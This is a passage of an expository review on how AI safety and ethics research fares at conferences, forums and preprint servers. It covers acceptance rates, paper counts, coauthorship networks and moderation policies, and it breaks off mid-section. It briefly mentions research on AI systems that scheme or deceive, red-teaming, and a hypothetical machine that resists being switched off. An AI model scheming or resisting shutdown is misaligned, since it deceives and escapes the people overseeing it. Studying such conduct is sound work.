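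Xu and colleagues also looked at the areas that authors choose when they submit. In 2024 one of these, "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", was among the three most disadvantaged. This is the closest evidence to a direct finding that ICLR disfavored safety and ethics papers, but Xu and colleagues warn that the label existed for only one year and that its definition may have been ambiguous. The label also combines fairness, safety and privacy, so a low rate for one could hide a normal rate for another.

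The other two areas with the lowest acceptance rates were general machine learning and representation learning for images, sound and language. Both had more papers than societal considerations in the sample used by *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of AI-written reviews (786 and 1,037, compared with 535). Representation learning is clearly part of machine learning, since the conference is named after it, so a low acceptance rate is not enough to show that reviewers regard a subject as outside the field.

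Research on hallucination mitigation, which tries to stop language models from stating falsehoods, is close to safety and did well at ICLR. The conference accepted 41.0 percent of 39 such papers in 2025, compared with an average of 32.2 percent. In 2026 it accepted 28.7 percent of 108, compared with an average of 28.5 percent. Xu and colleagues singled this topic out because it was growing fast, and new topics generally had higher acceptance rates than old ones. Its success may therefore owe more to fashion than to a change in attitudes toward safety.

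Comparing papers with the same score is a stricter test because it partly accounts for differences in quality. Among papers with an average reviewer score of about 5 out of 10, ICLR accepted 52.6 percent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 percent in the five least successful. Those topics are extremes, and in 2026 the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Even so, topic helped predict the decision after the researchers controlled for score and year.

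Xu and colleagues do not conclude that area chairs were biased. Reviewers in one specialty may be stricter than those in another, and an area chair who knows this has good reason to treat a score of 5 from each differently. They also mention that papers with less conventional kinds of contribution had been at a disadvantage at ACL, but not in 2023, when the organizers deliberately matched reviewers to the type of contribution. This suggests that the choice of reviewers matters. AAAI's separate alignment track takes much the same approach to safety papers.

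A proper test would identify safety papers by their content, separate them from fairness papers, and compare the acceptance rates of both groups over several years with those of other papers that had the same scores. ICLR's public records contain most of the necessary data. The test would still miss researchers who expected a poor reception and sent their work to FAccT or posted it on a forum instead, because acceptance rates cover only submitted papers.

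## How many safety and ethics papers the main conferences accept

Researchers can count the accepted papers on safety or ethics because conferences publish them, even where rejected papers stay private. A raw count is misleading, however, because the conferences have grown so much. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a subject whose share stayed the same would have about ten times as many papers. Tao and Varshney's earlier count of arXiv papers relied on tags that authors chose. Newer studies use language models to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, based on definitions that the researchers supply.

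### Growth in papers and growth in share

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks from 2020 to 2025. Seven of the conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and ACL, cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general. The other three, FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO, specialize in ethics and society.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort each paper into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. The model assigned unclear cases to safety or ethics, which produced 8,374 candidates. A second model then scored how central safety or ethics was to each candidate, and Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it was minor. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

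| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9-fold |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
| Safety's share | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13-fold |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8-fold |
| Ethics' share | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3-fold |

The number of accepted safety papers grew about 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, because the total number of accepted papers grew 2.9-fold and safety's share of them grew 13-fold. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025. Most of the growth came after 2023, as safety's share rose from 1.5 percent that year to 4.0 percent in 2024. Ethics stayed between about 5 and 7 percent throughout.

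The 38-fold figure depends on the small number of safety papers counted in 2020. If the models missed ten that year, the true rise was still 29-fold, and the share grew tenfold instead of 13-fold.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running another company's language model on samples of the papers. The two models' labels matched closely on which papers to keep as candidates (a kappa of 0.89) but only moderately on whether the concern was central enough to count (0.46). One of the researchers then read the abstracts of the papers that the models labeled differently, and sided with the original label in 29 of the 34 disagreements about centrality. That result is reassuring, but the check can't detect papers that both models got wrong.

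Errors of this size could hardly produce a tenfold rise in share, but they could affect the finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025, when the difference was only 69 papers. Safety's lead is firmer at the seven general conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers that year. Ethics' share at those conferences had also grown since 2020. The three specialized conferences published only 138 papers in 2020, so at least 180 of that year's 318 ethics papers must have appeared at the general ones. If nearly all of the 138 were about ethics, the share rose from about 3 percent to 4.2 percent.

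### How the definition changes the total

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety. It covers research that aims to understand very capable AI systems, make them behave as people intend, or prevent catastrophes, misuse and the loss of human control. They took the definition from AI companies' safety policies and recent research agendas. They classified work on the robustness of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, as reliability.

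Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness and interpretability in general. They began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, though the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. They needed the second step because, in a test set of unrelated papers, the safety terms matched 41 percent and the ethics terms matched 56 percent.

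Roytburg and Miller ended up with 6,442 papers, about as many as Silva and Oduro's 6,408. Roytburg and Miller's set has nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro's has almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

Silva and Oduro compared the labels on 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections. They had given the same label to 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers, but to only 27 percent of the safety papers. They had put about a third of the safety papers in reliability, another third in general machine learning and a tenth in ethics. Researchers evidently agree much more on what AI ethics is than on what AI safety is.

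The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, defines AI safety differently and even more broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but leaves out most research on privacy and arguments about what fairness means. ETO would therefore count a paper on a biased hiring algorithm as safety, while Silva and Oduro would count it as ethics. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

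| Study | What it counts as safety | Where it looked | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Work on highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Also robustness and interpretability in general | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 that also use ethics terms |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and some individuals | Publications up to July 2025, not all peer-reviewed | 1,780 |
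| ETO | Making AI perform as intended with few side effects | English-language research, 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

The last figure is so large partly because ETO also searched journals and smaller conferences. The comparison of 4,317 shared papers is better evidence of how definitions affect the count, because only the labels differ.

The definition also affects when safety research appears to have started growing. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) found strong growth, with interpretability and explainable AI contributing the most. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, found increasing growth from 2016, and much of the work it covers is on safe reinforcement learning. Machine learning researchers were publishing a good deal of safety research well before 2020 by these broader standards, but very little by Silva and Oduro's.

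Silva and Oduro count an interpretability paper as safety if it gives general insight into how models, even toy ones, represent information or reason. Without interpretability papers and the few monitoring papers grouped with them, safety would still have grown from about 15 papers in 2020 to about 865 in 2025, but it would not have overtaken ethics.

### What the accepted safety papers study

Three topics make up 72 percent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Interpretability accounts for 761, red-teaming (attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave) for 422, and training models to behave as intended for 398.

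Only 1.3 percent of the safety papers cover the topics closest to catastrophic risk. Fourteen deal with AI systems that scheme or deceive, 11 with testing for dangerous capabilities, two with controlling systems that may be working against their users, and one with biological risks.

The 1.3 percent probably understates how much research bears on catastrophe, because each paper is counted under only one primary topic. A classifier could file the imagined paper on poisoning advice under red-teaming or dangerous capabilities, and only the second would add to the 28. Silva and Oduro also excluded separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well publish a test of dangerous capabilities. Still, tripling the share would leave it below 4 percent.

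The mix of topics in safety research also changed as the field grew. Interpretability and monitoring fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, which studies idealized agents mathematically, had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, although Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". Its share fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent because the number of other safety papers grew much faster.

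The accepted safety papers rely heavily on measurements of models:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers can learn a lot about whether a chatbot gives out poison recipes without recruiting volunteers, but they have to study people and institutions to find out whether users act on its advice or whether hospital staff notice its mistakes. About one safety paper in a hundred does this. Selbst and colleagues had criticized much the same omission in fairness research. Silva and Oduro did not classify the evidence in ordinary machine learning papers, so we can't tell from their figures whether safety researchers study people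 less often than other machine learning researchers do.

### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro counted papers to test an argument that draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety does something similar, because it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. AI companies' safety policies typically require action when a model could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, or could escape human control. Most set no such threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia and Cohere have policies that cover it.

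The researchers stated beforehand which results would count against their argument. One such result was a rise in research on racial harm at the general conferences alongside safety research, which they did not find. They found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55 percent of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of all the papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

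Silva and Oduro classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that this makes the result partly true by definition, so they rely on three measures that they consider independent of the labels. Two of these, where the papers appeared and what vocabulary they used, are largely independent. The third, how often safety papers mention race, is not, because the rules would usually have already classified a paper centered on race as ethics.

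Another rule weakens their comparison of how often the two fields mention harm to people (11 percent of safety papers and 78 percent of ethics papers). Mentioning only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general did not count, so a paper on preventing a chatbot from helping with a chemical attack could be classed as mentioning no harm to people. The models also read only titles and abstracts, so they missed anything discussed later in the paper. The 11 percent figure shows that safety researchers seldom name the people at risk in their abstracts, but it doesn't measure how much they care about those people.

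Silva and Oduro's best evidence concerns the side effects of safety measures. Several papers they found report that filtering toxic language, or training models to avoid it, harms people who speak African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks what these people say is failing as a safety measure for them, but the researchers who studied these failures presented them as ethics, so safety researchers who read only safety papers could easily miss the problem.

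Abstracts aren't enough to explain this pattern. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely, and they connect this to what they see as the safety movement's roots in eugenics. A division of labor would also produce similar counts, since researchers who study discrimination have had their own conferences since 2018 and may prefer reviewers who know the subject.

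### Who works with whom

Safety and ethics researchers often publish at the same conferences, but they mostly write papers within their own group. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at general conferences. Roytburg and Miller studied the 4,564 people with at least two papers in their collection, and found that 83.1 percent of the pairs who had written together were both in safety or both in ethics. If the two groups were about equal in size, labelling people at random would give roughly 50 percent.

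Part of that figure comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller classify authors by the keywords in their papers. A pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any paper, and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords. Coauthors share their paper's keywords, so a pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author. Every link between the two sides must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, and 51 percent of the authors in the network had one. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83 percent as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on one field, which is hard to reconcile with so many mixed authors.

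Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate people who haven't worked together. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were assigned at random, which suggests some separation. But by this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. The appendix reports that such chains connect only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6 percent of pairs of safety authors.

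Only 609 of the 6,442 papers, or 9.5 percent, contain keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller call this structure fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration reflects a few prolific researchers having many co-authors.

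To check the language model's filtering, two people reviewed 120 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be simple agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. The filtering may still be good, since the people agreed with the model about as often as they agreed with each other.

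People can share a problem without sharing a paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the two communities deal with their disagreements:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** researchers avoid the dispute, for instance by saying they only want to get on with the technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** both sides attend the same events but keep to their own panels and agendas.
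- **Critical bridging:** they state where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

The conference data look most like compartmentalized coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, and they looked for shared problems by coding the titles and abstracts of the 3,550 papers in their dataset. Safety and ethics researchers both study misleading benchmarks, malicious use, opaque training data and how to teach a system what people value. Both also want AI systems to be explainable, but ethics researchers want explanations that help hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers want to understand the system well enough to prevent the failure. The same research on a model's internals could serve both purposes.

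They also found that safety abstracts were becoming more similar to ethics abstracts over time, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. One person coded all the papers, and many of the safety papers came from laboratories' websites. The study therefore shows which subjects the papers cover, but its nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers don't measure how many of each the conferences accept.

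### Methods or language models?

Safety's share may have grown because safety researchers adopted methods that reviewers respect, or because language models became the field's main object of study.

The make-up of the accepted papers supports the first explanation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* reports that about 92 percent of papers at five leading conferences are empirical, and safety papers are now mostly empirical too. Papers that rely mainly on argument remained rare. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers on policy, strategy or the welfare of AI systems in six years. The timing fits this explanation less well. Papers setting out research agendas had shown how to turn safety concerns into experiments by 2016, and simulated test environments followed in 2017, but safety's share was still 0.5 percent in 2020.

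The rise of language models fits the timing much better. Red-teaming, safeguards and training for better behavior grew as companies released chatbots, and safety's share rose fastest just afterwards. However, part of this connection comes from how Silva and Oduro define safety. A researcher might have spent 2020 finding small changes to photographs that fool an image classifier, and 2024 finding strange strings of text that fool a chatbot. Under their definition, the earlier work counts as reliability and the later work as safety, although the methods and reasons may have been similar. Some of the 13-fold growth in share must therefore come from researchers who changed what they were attacking without becoming more interested in safety.

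Language models can't be the whole explanation either, because they also gave ethics researchers plenty to study. Papers on racial harm from generative models rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025, yet ethics' overall share grew only slightly. Something else must have favored safety, or at least the kinds of work that Silva and Oduro classify as safety. Grants, company jobs and government demand are plausible causes, but none of these three studies measured them.

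A better test would be to calculate the share of language model papers that concern safety each year. If that share stayed flat, safety research grew because language model research grew. If it rose, safety also gained standing among researchers who already worked on language models. The existing evidence suggests that language models started the growth, and that the field's usual methods determined which safety researchers benefited.

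Counts of accepted papers cannot show how reviewers treated the subject, because they leave out rejections. The 34 safety papers accepted in 2020 may have come from 100 submissions or from 1,000. If reviewers accepted a quarter of safety submissions in both 2020 and 2025, the whole increase came from more submissions, and reviewers need not have changed their minds. Similarly, the ten conferences accepted six papers on AI strategy and forecasting in six years, but that count doesn't show whether reviewers rejected hundreds of others or hardly anyone submitted one.

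## How forums and preprint servers moderated the subject

Some safety research is missing from the conference counts because nobody submitted it. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities tended to give for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to write one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* repeats the list, which does not include hostile reviewers. Some of these researchers publish mainly on forums, and others post preprints on arXiv.

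Moderators of forums and preprint servers can reject a contribution for several reasons that its author can't tell apart. Suppose a forum moderator removes a post on testing whether a chatbot will help plan a poisoning. The moderator may think that the subject doesn't belong on the forum, that the tests are poor, that the comments will turn into a fight, or that ten similar posts this week are enough. Only in the first case has the moderator judged AI safety to be off topic.

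### General technical forums

Hacker News is a discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator, where users submit links, vote for them and flag those they think break the rules. The rules allow anything "that good hackers would find interesting" but treat most stories about politics, crime, sports or celebrities as off-topic, unless they are evidence of some interesting new phenomenon. This policy dates from at least 2013, when EzGraphs, in *Ask HN*, quoted almost the same wording in a complaint about the number of political stories. The off-topic list doesn't mention AI safety or AI ethics, so anyone who wanted to exclude a story about either would have to class it as politics or ordinary news.

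Hacker News tried a stricter rule in December 2016, after the American presidential election. Daniel Gackle, who posts there as dang, declared a "Political Detox Week" in a notice headed *Tell HN*. Quartz's article *Silicon Valley's premier news source is halting all political debate* identified him as the head of the site's community. Gackle asked users to flag political stories, and political arguments under other stories, and promised that moderators would remove them. He wanted to keep the site civil, and thought political conflict made people tribal and drove out the curiosity the site existed for.

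In a reply, dang explained that he was targeting "pure politics", meaning conflicts over party, ideology, nation, race, gender, class and religion. Stories about other subjects with a political side, such as software patents, were still allowed, though he wanted users to err on the side of flagging that week. These conflicts overlap much more with AI ethics than with AI safety. For example, a story about software that misidentifies Black faces concerns race, while one about a machine that resists being switched off involves none of the conflicts he named. The rule could therefore have removed more ethics stories than safety stories, but there is no count to show whether it did.

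Users disagreed about the weeklong ban. One argued that forbidding politics protects the status quo. A British user valued the site's discussions of job automation and electronic surveillance, and expected a total ban to be as subjective as the case-by-case moderation it replaced. Another supported the ban but thought incivility was the wrong target, because a long-standing member had calmly proposed deporting or murdering Jews.

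The experiment ended early. A few years later, dang rejected a general ban on political stories. He argued that almost everything is politically provocative to somebody, so moderators would have to remove most stories about economics, history and business, and many that seem purely technical. He also refused to allow everything, writing in another comment that the site had a specific mandate and comparing its limits to not letting people walk their dogs in a library.

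Users as well as moderators can bury a story. In 2014 edwintorok shared *Hacker News metrics*, a blog post that had measured the site's rankings and concluded that its algorithm tended to penalize stories on social issues. Someone replying on the site's behalf denied this and attributed most of the effect to users' flags and to software that detects coordinated voting. The person admitted a couple of special cases, which the site turns off once a wave of stories subsides. For example, the site had once weakly penalized stories about the US National Security Agency to stop follow-up stories from clogging the front page. Users' flags are harder to interpret than that penalty, since people may flag a story about discrimination because they find it off-topic, dislike it or dread the comments.

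Volume was also a concern at r/MachineLearning, Reddit's main forum for the field, when Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020. Separate threads on the dispute kept appearing, so the moderators gathered the discussion into a single "megathread". This let people keep discussing the subject without it filling the forum.

Artificial Intelligence Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, invites conceptual questions about AI, including social ones, and generally sends programming problems to other sites in its network. A question about whether people could lose control of an AI system is therefore more likely to be accepted there than one about a bug in a training script. This is almost the opposite of the boundary that safety researchers feared at conferences.

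### Who may publish on the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum covers only AI safety, so its moderators mainly judge quality and trust. The team behind LessWrong, a forum about improving human reasoning, opened it in 2018. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the trial version to July and the official launch to October. The founders thought immediate publication and public voting would serve a young field better than a journal or conference.

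The AI Alignment Forum's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the forum's membership in 2021 at about 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review, and their posts also appear automatically on LessWrong. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum, or they can submit it directly. The forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success* notice promises a decision on direct submissions within three days. In the meantime, the post is public on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it. A rejected post therefore remains public but doesn't get the Alignment Forum's specialist audience.

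To join the Alignment Forum, a person usually needs several existing members to be excited about their work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, even for someone who does it very well. The guide's reason is that every member can promote other people's posts. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator recalled going through old applications and approving three or four people, one of whom had to ask why they had been approved. People usually got in by writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, having a name the moderator recognized from good alignment work, or attending certain events.

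*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes one researcher's failed attempt to join the forum. The researcher and Owen Shen had written a long post summarizing 70 papers on interpretable machine learning, which the forum had published, but the researcher's membership application went unanswered for months. In the discussion that followed, the researcher said that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum, and warned that outsiders might see an old boys' club.

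A moderator replied that the team had considered the researcher and decided against membership for the time being. The moderator said membership was more like a seat on a conference committee than the right to submit a paper, and that outsiders can't easily get those seats either. Explaining every decision about a post, the moderator added, would take two or three full-time staff. This answer is reasonable for membership but weaker for posts, because conferences at least send written reviews to the authors they reject.

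The moderator also acknowledged that the forum's team might have undervalued interpretability, the research on making models transparent. This work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the team had seen less of it. In Silva and Oduro's count, interpretability later became the largest group of safety papers at the main conferences. The specialist forum was slower than the general field to recognize this kind of safety research.

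The forum polled 34 of its early users on how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. According to *Welcome and FAQ*, typical posts forecasting artificial general intelligence scored 2.2 out of 5, which meant roughly once every few months.

On LessWrong, where AI risk is a favorite subject, moderators have a more basic concern with the quality of posts. They have told some new users that posts consisting mostly of links to papers are usually the work of cranks or AI-generated speculation, and they reject text that a language model wrote or edited. One author, who had questioned three chatbots at length about the chance of catastrophe, reported that LessWrong rejected the work under a policy against treating language models as test subjects. The author then looked for someone to endorse it for arXiv.

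### A separate system of credit

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes these forums as part of a community that both recruits people and produces knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models, while spending evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Each step leads to the next without requiring acceptance by a conference.

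In the safety community, a promoted post, a prize or praise from a known researcher can partly serve the purpose that publications serve for a university researcher. Money helped this system grow, and Ahmed and colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, which supported many of the community's organizations. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed the fund in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't study other communities, so they can't show whether safety researchers depend on personal ties more than ethics researchers or ordinary machine learning researchers do.

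A link to the paper on LessWrong drew three comments, none of which discussed its argument. A reader found the introduction hard to follow, the person who had posted the link apologized for the confusion, and in the third comment, someone suggested minor formatting changes to make papers and abstracts easier to read.

### For and against insularity

The main argument for publishing outside the conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect transformative AI within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Hiring acquaintances also saves effort. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said that he has to vet a stranger but can simply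 message someone he already knows.

Altair's example also shows that a good researcher whom nobody knows starts at a disadvantage. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with the main academic venues and so rediscover existing methods. Other critics have compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. They worry that a small group of authors who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into ambiguous behavior.

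The complaint about rediscovery is easier to check, because anyone can compare the new method with the old one. Outside reviewers who know the older literature would catch some of these cases. They would be less reliable at judging whether an experiment on scheming proves what its authors think it does, given how often two NeurIPS committees reached different decisions about the same paper.

Funding ties the network more closely together. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. It has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which belongs to the network its article criticizes.

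Academics also did some of the excluding. Krueger recalled that until recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger also warned LessWrong's users that some established researchers considered them very confident but poorly informed, partly because unsupported claims had circulated on the site. When each side expects the other to waste its time, safety researchers stop submitting, and reviewers see too little of their better work to change their minds. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, so the mutual distrust has at least weakened in universities.

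Many people in the field also wanted more formal review, according to *Review AI Alignment posts*, but its author hesitated to set up anything official because alignment researchers had too few shared standards of quality. A journal would have to settle on some. In the discussion under *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. The organizers had not yet decided which kinds of alignment research to accept. They called scope "a big question" and suggested that supporters collect examples of the kind of paper they had in mind.

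### How arXiv sorts papers

arXiv's moderators sort papers into categories, and the category affects who hears about them. Authors propose a main category, such as Machine Learning or Computers and Society, and can ask for the paper to appear in others as well. A moderator may change the main category, add further ones or remove any that seem inappropriate. arXiv announces each paper in the mailings for its categories. If a moderator moved a paper on chatbot safety to Computers and Society and removed the Machine Learning listing, people who read only the machine learning mailing would miss it, although anyone could still find it by searching.

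Ashurst and colleagues' study of NeurIPS impact statements is listed under Computers and Society. That category is sensible, but Machine Learning would also fit because the study examines what machine learning researchers wrote in their own papers. The listing doesn't show whether the authors or a moderator chose the category. Tao and Varshney's count of papers on society has the same uncertainty, since the tags they used reflect moderators' decisions as well as authors' choices.

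Authors can appeal, but arXiv may first require them to publish the paper in a journal, and it gives no feedback with its final decision. An astronomer whose journal article arXiv placed in an unwanted category complained that it took more than three months to learn why, and doubted the explanation. Such stories are anecdotal, and this one does not involve AI, but they show how little an outsider can learn about the reasons for a classification.

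Some of arXiv's general rules could keep out writing about AI risk or ethics. arXiv typically doesn't accept opinion pieces, information about political causes or proposals for future research, according to its *Policies for specific content types*, though moderators apply the list with discretion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" consists largely of problems and experiments for others to take up, but arXiv has hosted it since 2016.

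### The position-paper rule and its effects

arXiv used to exercise similar discretion over review articles in computer science. 404 Media reports that it seldom took them but made exceptions for articles of academic interest by known researchers. The October 2025 requirement of prior peer review largely replaced that discretion, though arXiv described it as stricter enforcement of existing policy. Many recent submissions, it complained, were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Reporters had trouble with how narrow the rule was, and 404 Media had to correct a version of its story that suggested arXiv was refusing all computer science papers still under review.

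The rule is based on the type of paper and was a response to the volume of submissions, but it still affects safety researchers unevenly. A team that has tested a chatbot can post its results the same day, while a researcher who argues that nobody should build the chatbot must first pass peer review, for instance on a conference's position-paper track. Well-known researchers, who could once rely on their names, face a new requirement. Unknown researchers may benefit, because reviewers at conferences with anonymous submissions aren't told who wrote each paper.

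Writers can easily post an argument that arXiv refuses elsewhere online. The Stanford Digital Repository soon advertised itself to the university's computer scientists as a place to post such papers and get a permanent identifier for them, but it doesn't have arXiv's readers or standing. A commentator quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* said that in computer science a paper on arXiv can be "a status-conferring accomplishment". An argument about AI risk now reaches LessWrong's readers months before it can reach arXiv's, which gives writers another reason to stay within the community that critics call insular.

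arXiv tightened its rules again in 2026, this time for papers of every type. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. That is a ruling on quality, and a paper on poisoning tests and a paper on convex optimization can break it in the same way.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, responded to similar pressure by restricting papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. According to its director, Cohen (2026), it rejected papers that theorized about AI's future or that proposed or tested AI models, but accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. The restriction was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors to go elsewhere. SocArXiv would have rejected a paper on poisoning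 tests as too technical, even though a skeptical machine learning reviewer might have doubted that it was technical enough.

### What happens to refused work

The sites differ in how much of their moderation outsiders can examine.

| Site | What happens to a refused contribution | Whether outsiders can learn the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | "Dead" posts stay visible to users who change a setting, and enough users can restore one | Sometimes, from a moderator's comment |
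| LessWrong | Some rejected posts stay online | Often, from a standard list of reasons |
| Alignment Forum | The post usually stays on LessWrong | Rarely |
| arXiv | The paper never appears | No, because moderators keep submissions confidential |

Nobody appears to have systematically studied how these sites treated posts on AI safety or ethics. Moderators' explanations are evidence of policy, and complaints come mostly from people who lost moderation disputes, so neither can show how often a subject was turned away. Hacker News would be the easiest site to study first. *Stories removed from the Hacker News Front Page, updated in real time* (akyuu, January 2026) drew attention to a public log of stories that disappear from the site's front page. A researcher could use the log to compare how often stories about AI risk, AI ethics and ordinary machine learning disappear after reaching similar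 scores. The comparison would leave out stories that users flagged before they reached the front page. The researcher would also need the comments, or the moderators' help, to separate objections to a story's subject from objections to the quarrel in its comments.

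## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

Asking researchers is the simplest way to learn whether those who never publish on safety think the subject is worthless or leave it to others, since counts of papers can't show this. In 2020 two employees of Element AI, a company in Montreal, asked researchers about the impact statement that NeurIPS had just introduced.

### What authors thought of the 2020 rule

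For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault shared an anonymous questionnaire through social media, email lists and Slack channels. Fifty people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper that year. Anyone who saw the link could take part, so the response rate can't be calculated.

The great majority of submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 of 37 had written it without help from anyone but their coauthors. Almost half said it was not challenging. More than three-quarters believed nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90 percent thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

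Some comments were resentful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one person wrote, and another called the statement one more burden on overworked researchers. Others said the statement made them reflect on their work. Overall, 56 percent disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. Theorists were about equally split, although they were much more likely than most authors to opt out of the statement.

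When asked what would have helped, 92 percent of respondents wanted examples of good statements. That could reflect good intentions or a wish for something to copy. One respondent predicted that authors would soon look through earlier papers for "inspiration". The survey covered 37 submitters to a conference that received more than 9,000 papers, so the percentages are best read as showing which reactions existed, not how common they were.

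NeurIPS also surveyed its 2020 authors. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs gave no figures and also drew on a workshop and private conversations, so their summary can't show how many authors resented the rule. They responded by introducing the checklist and raising the page limit from eight to nine to make room for discussing harm.

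### Support depends on the question

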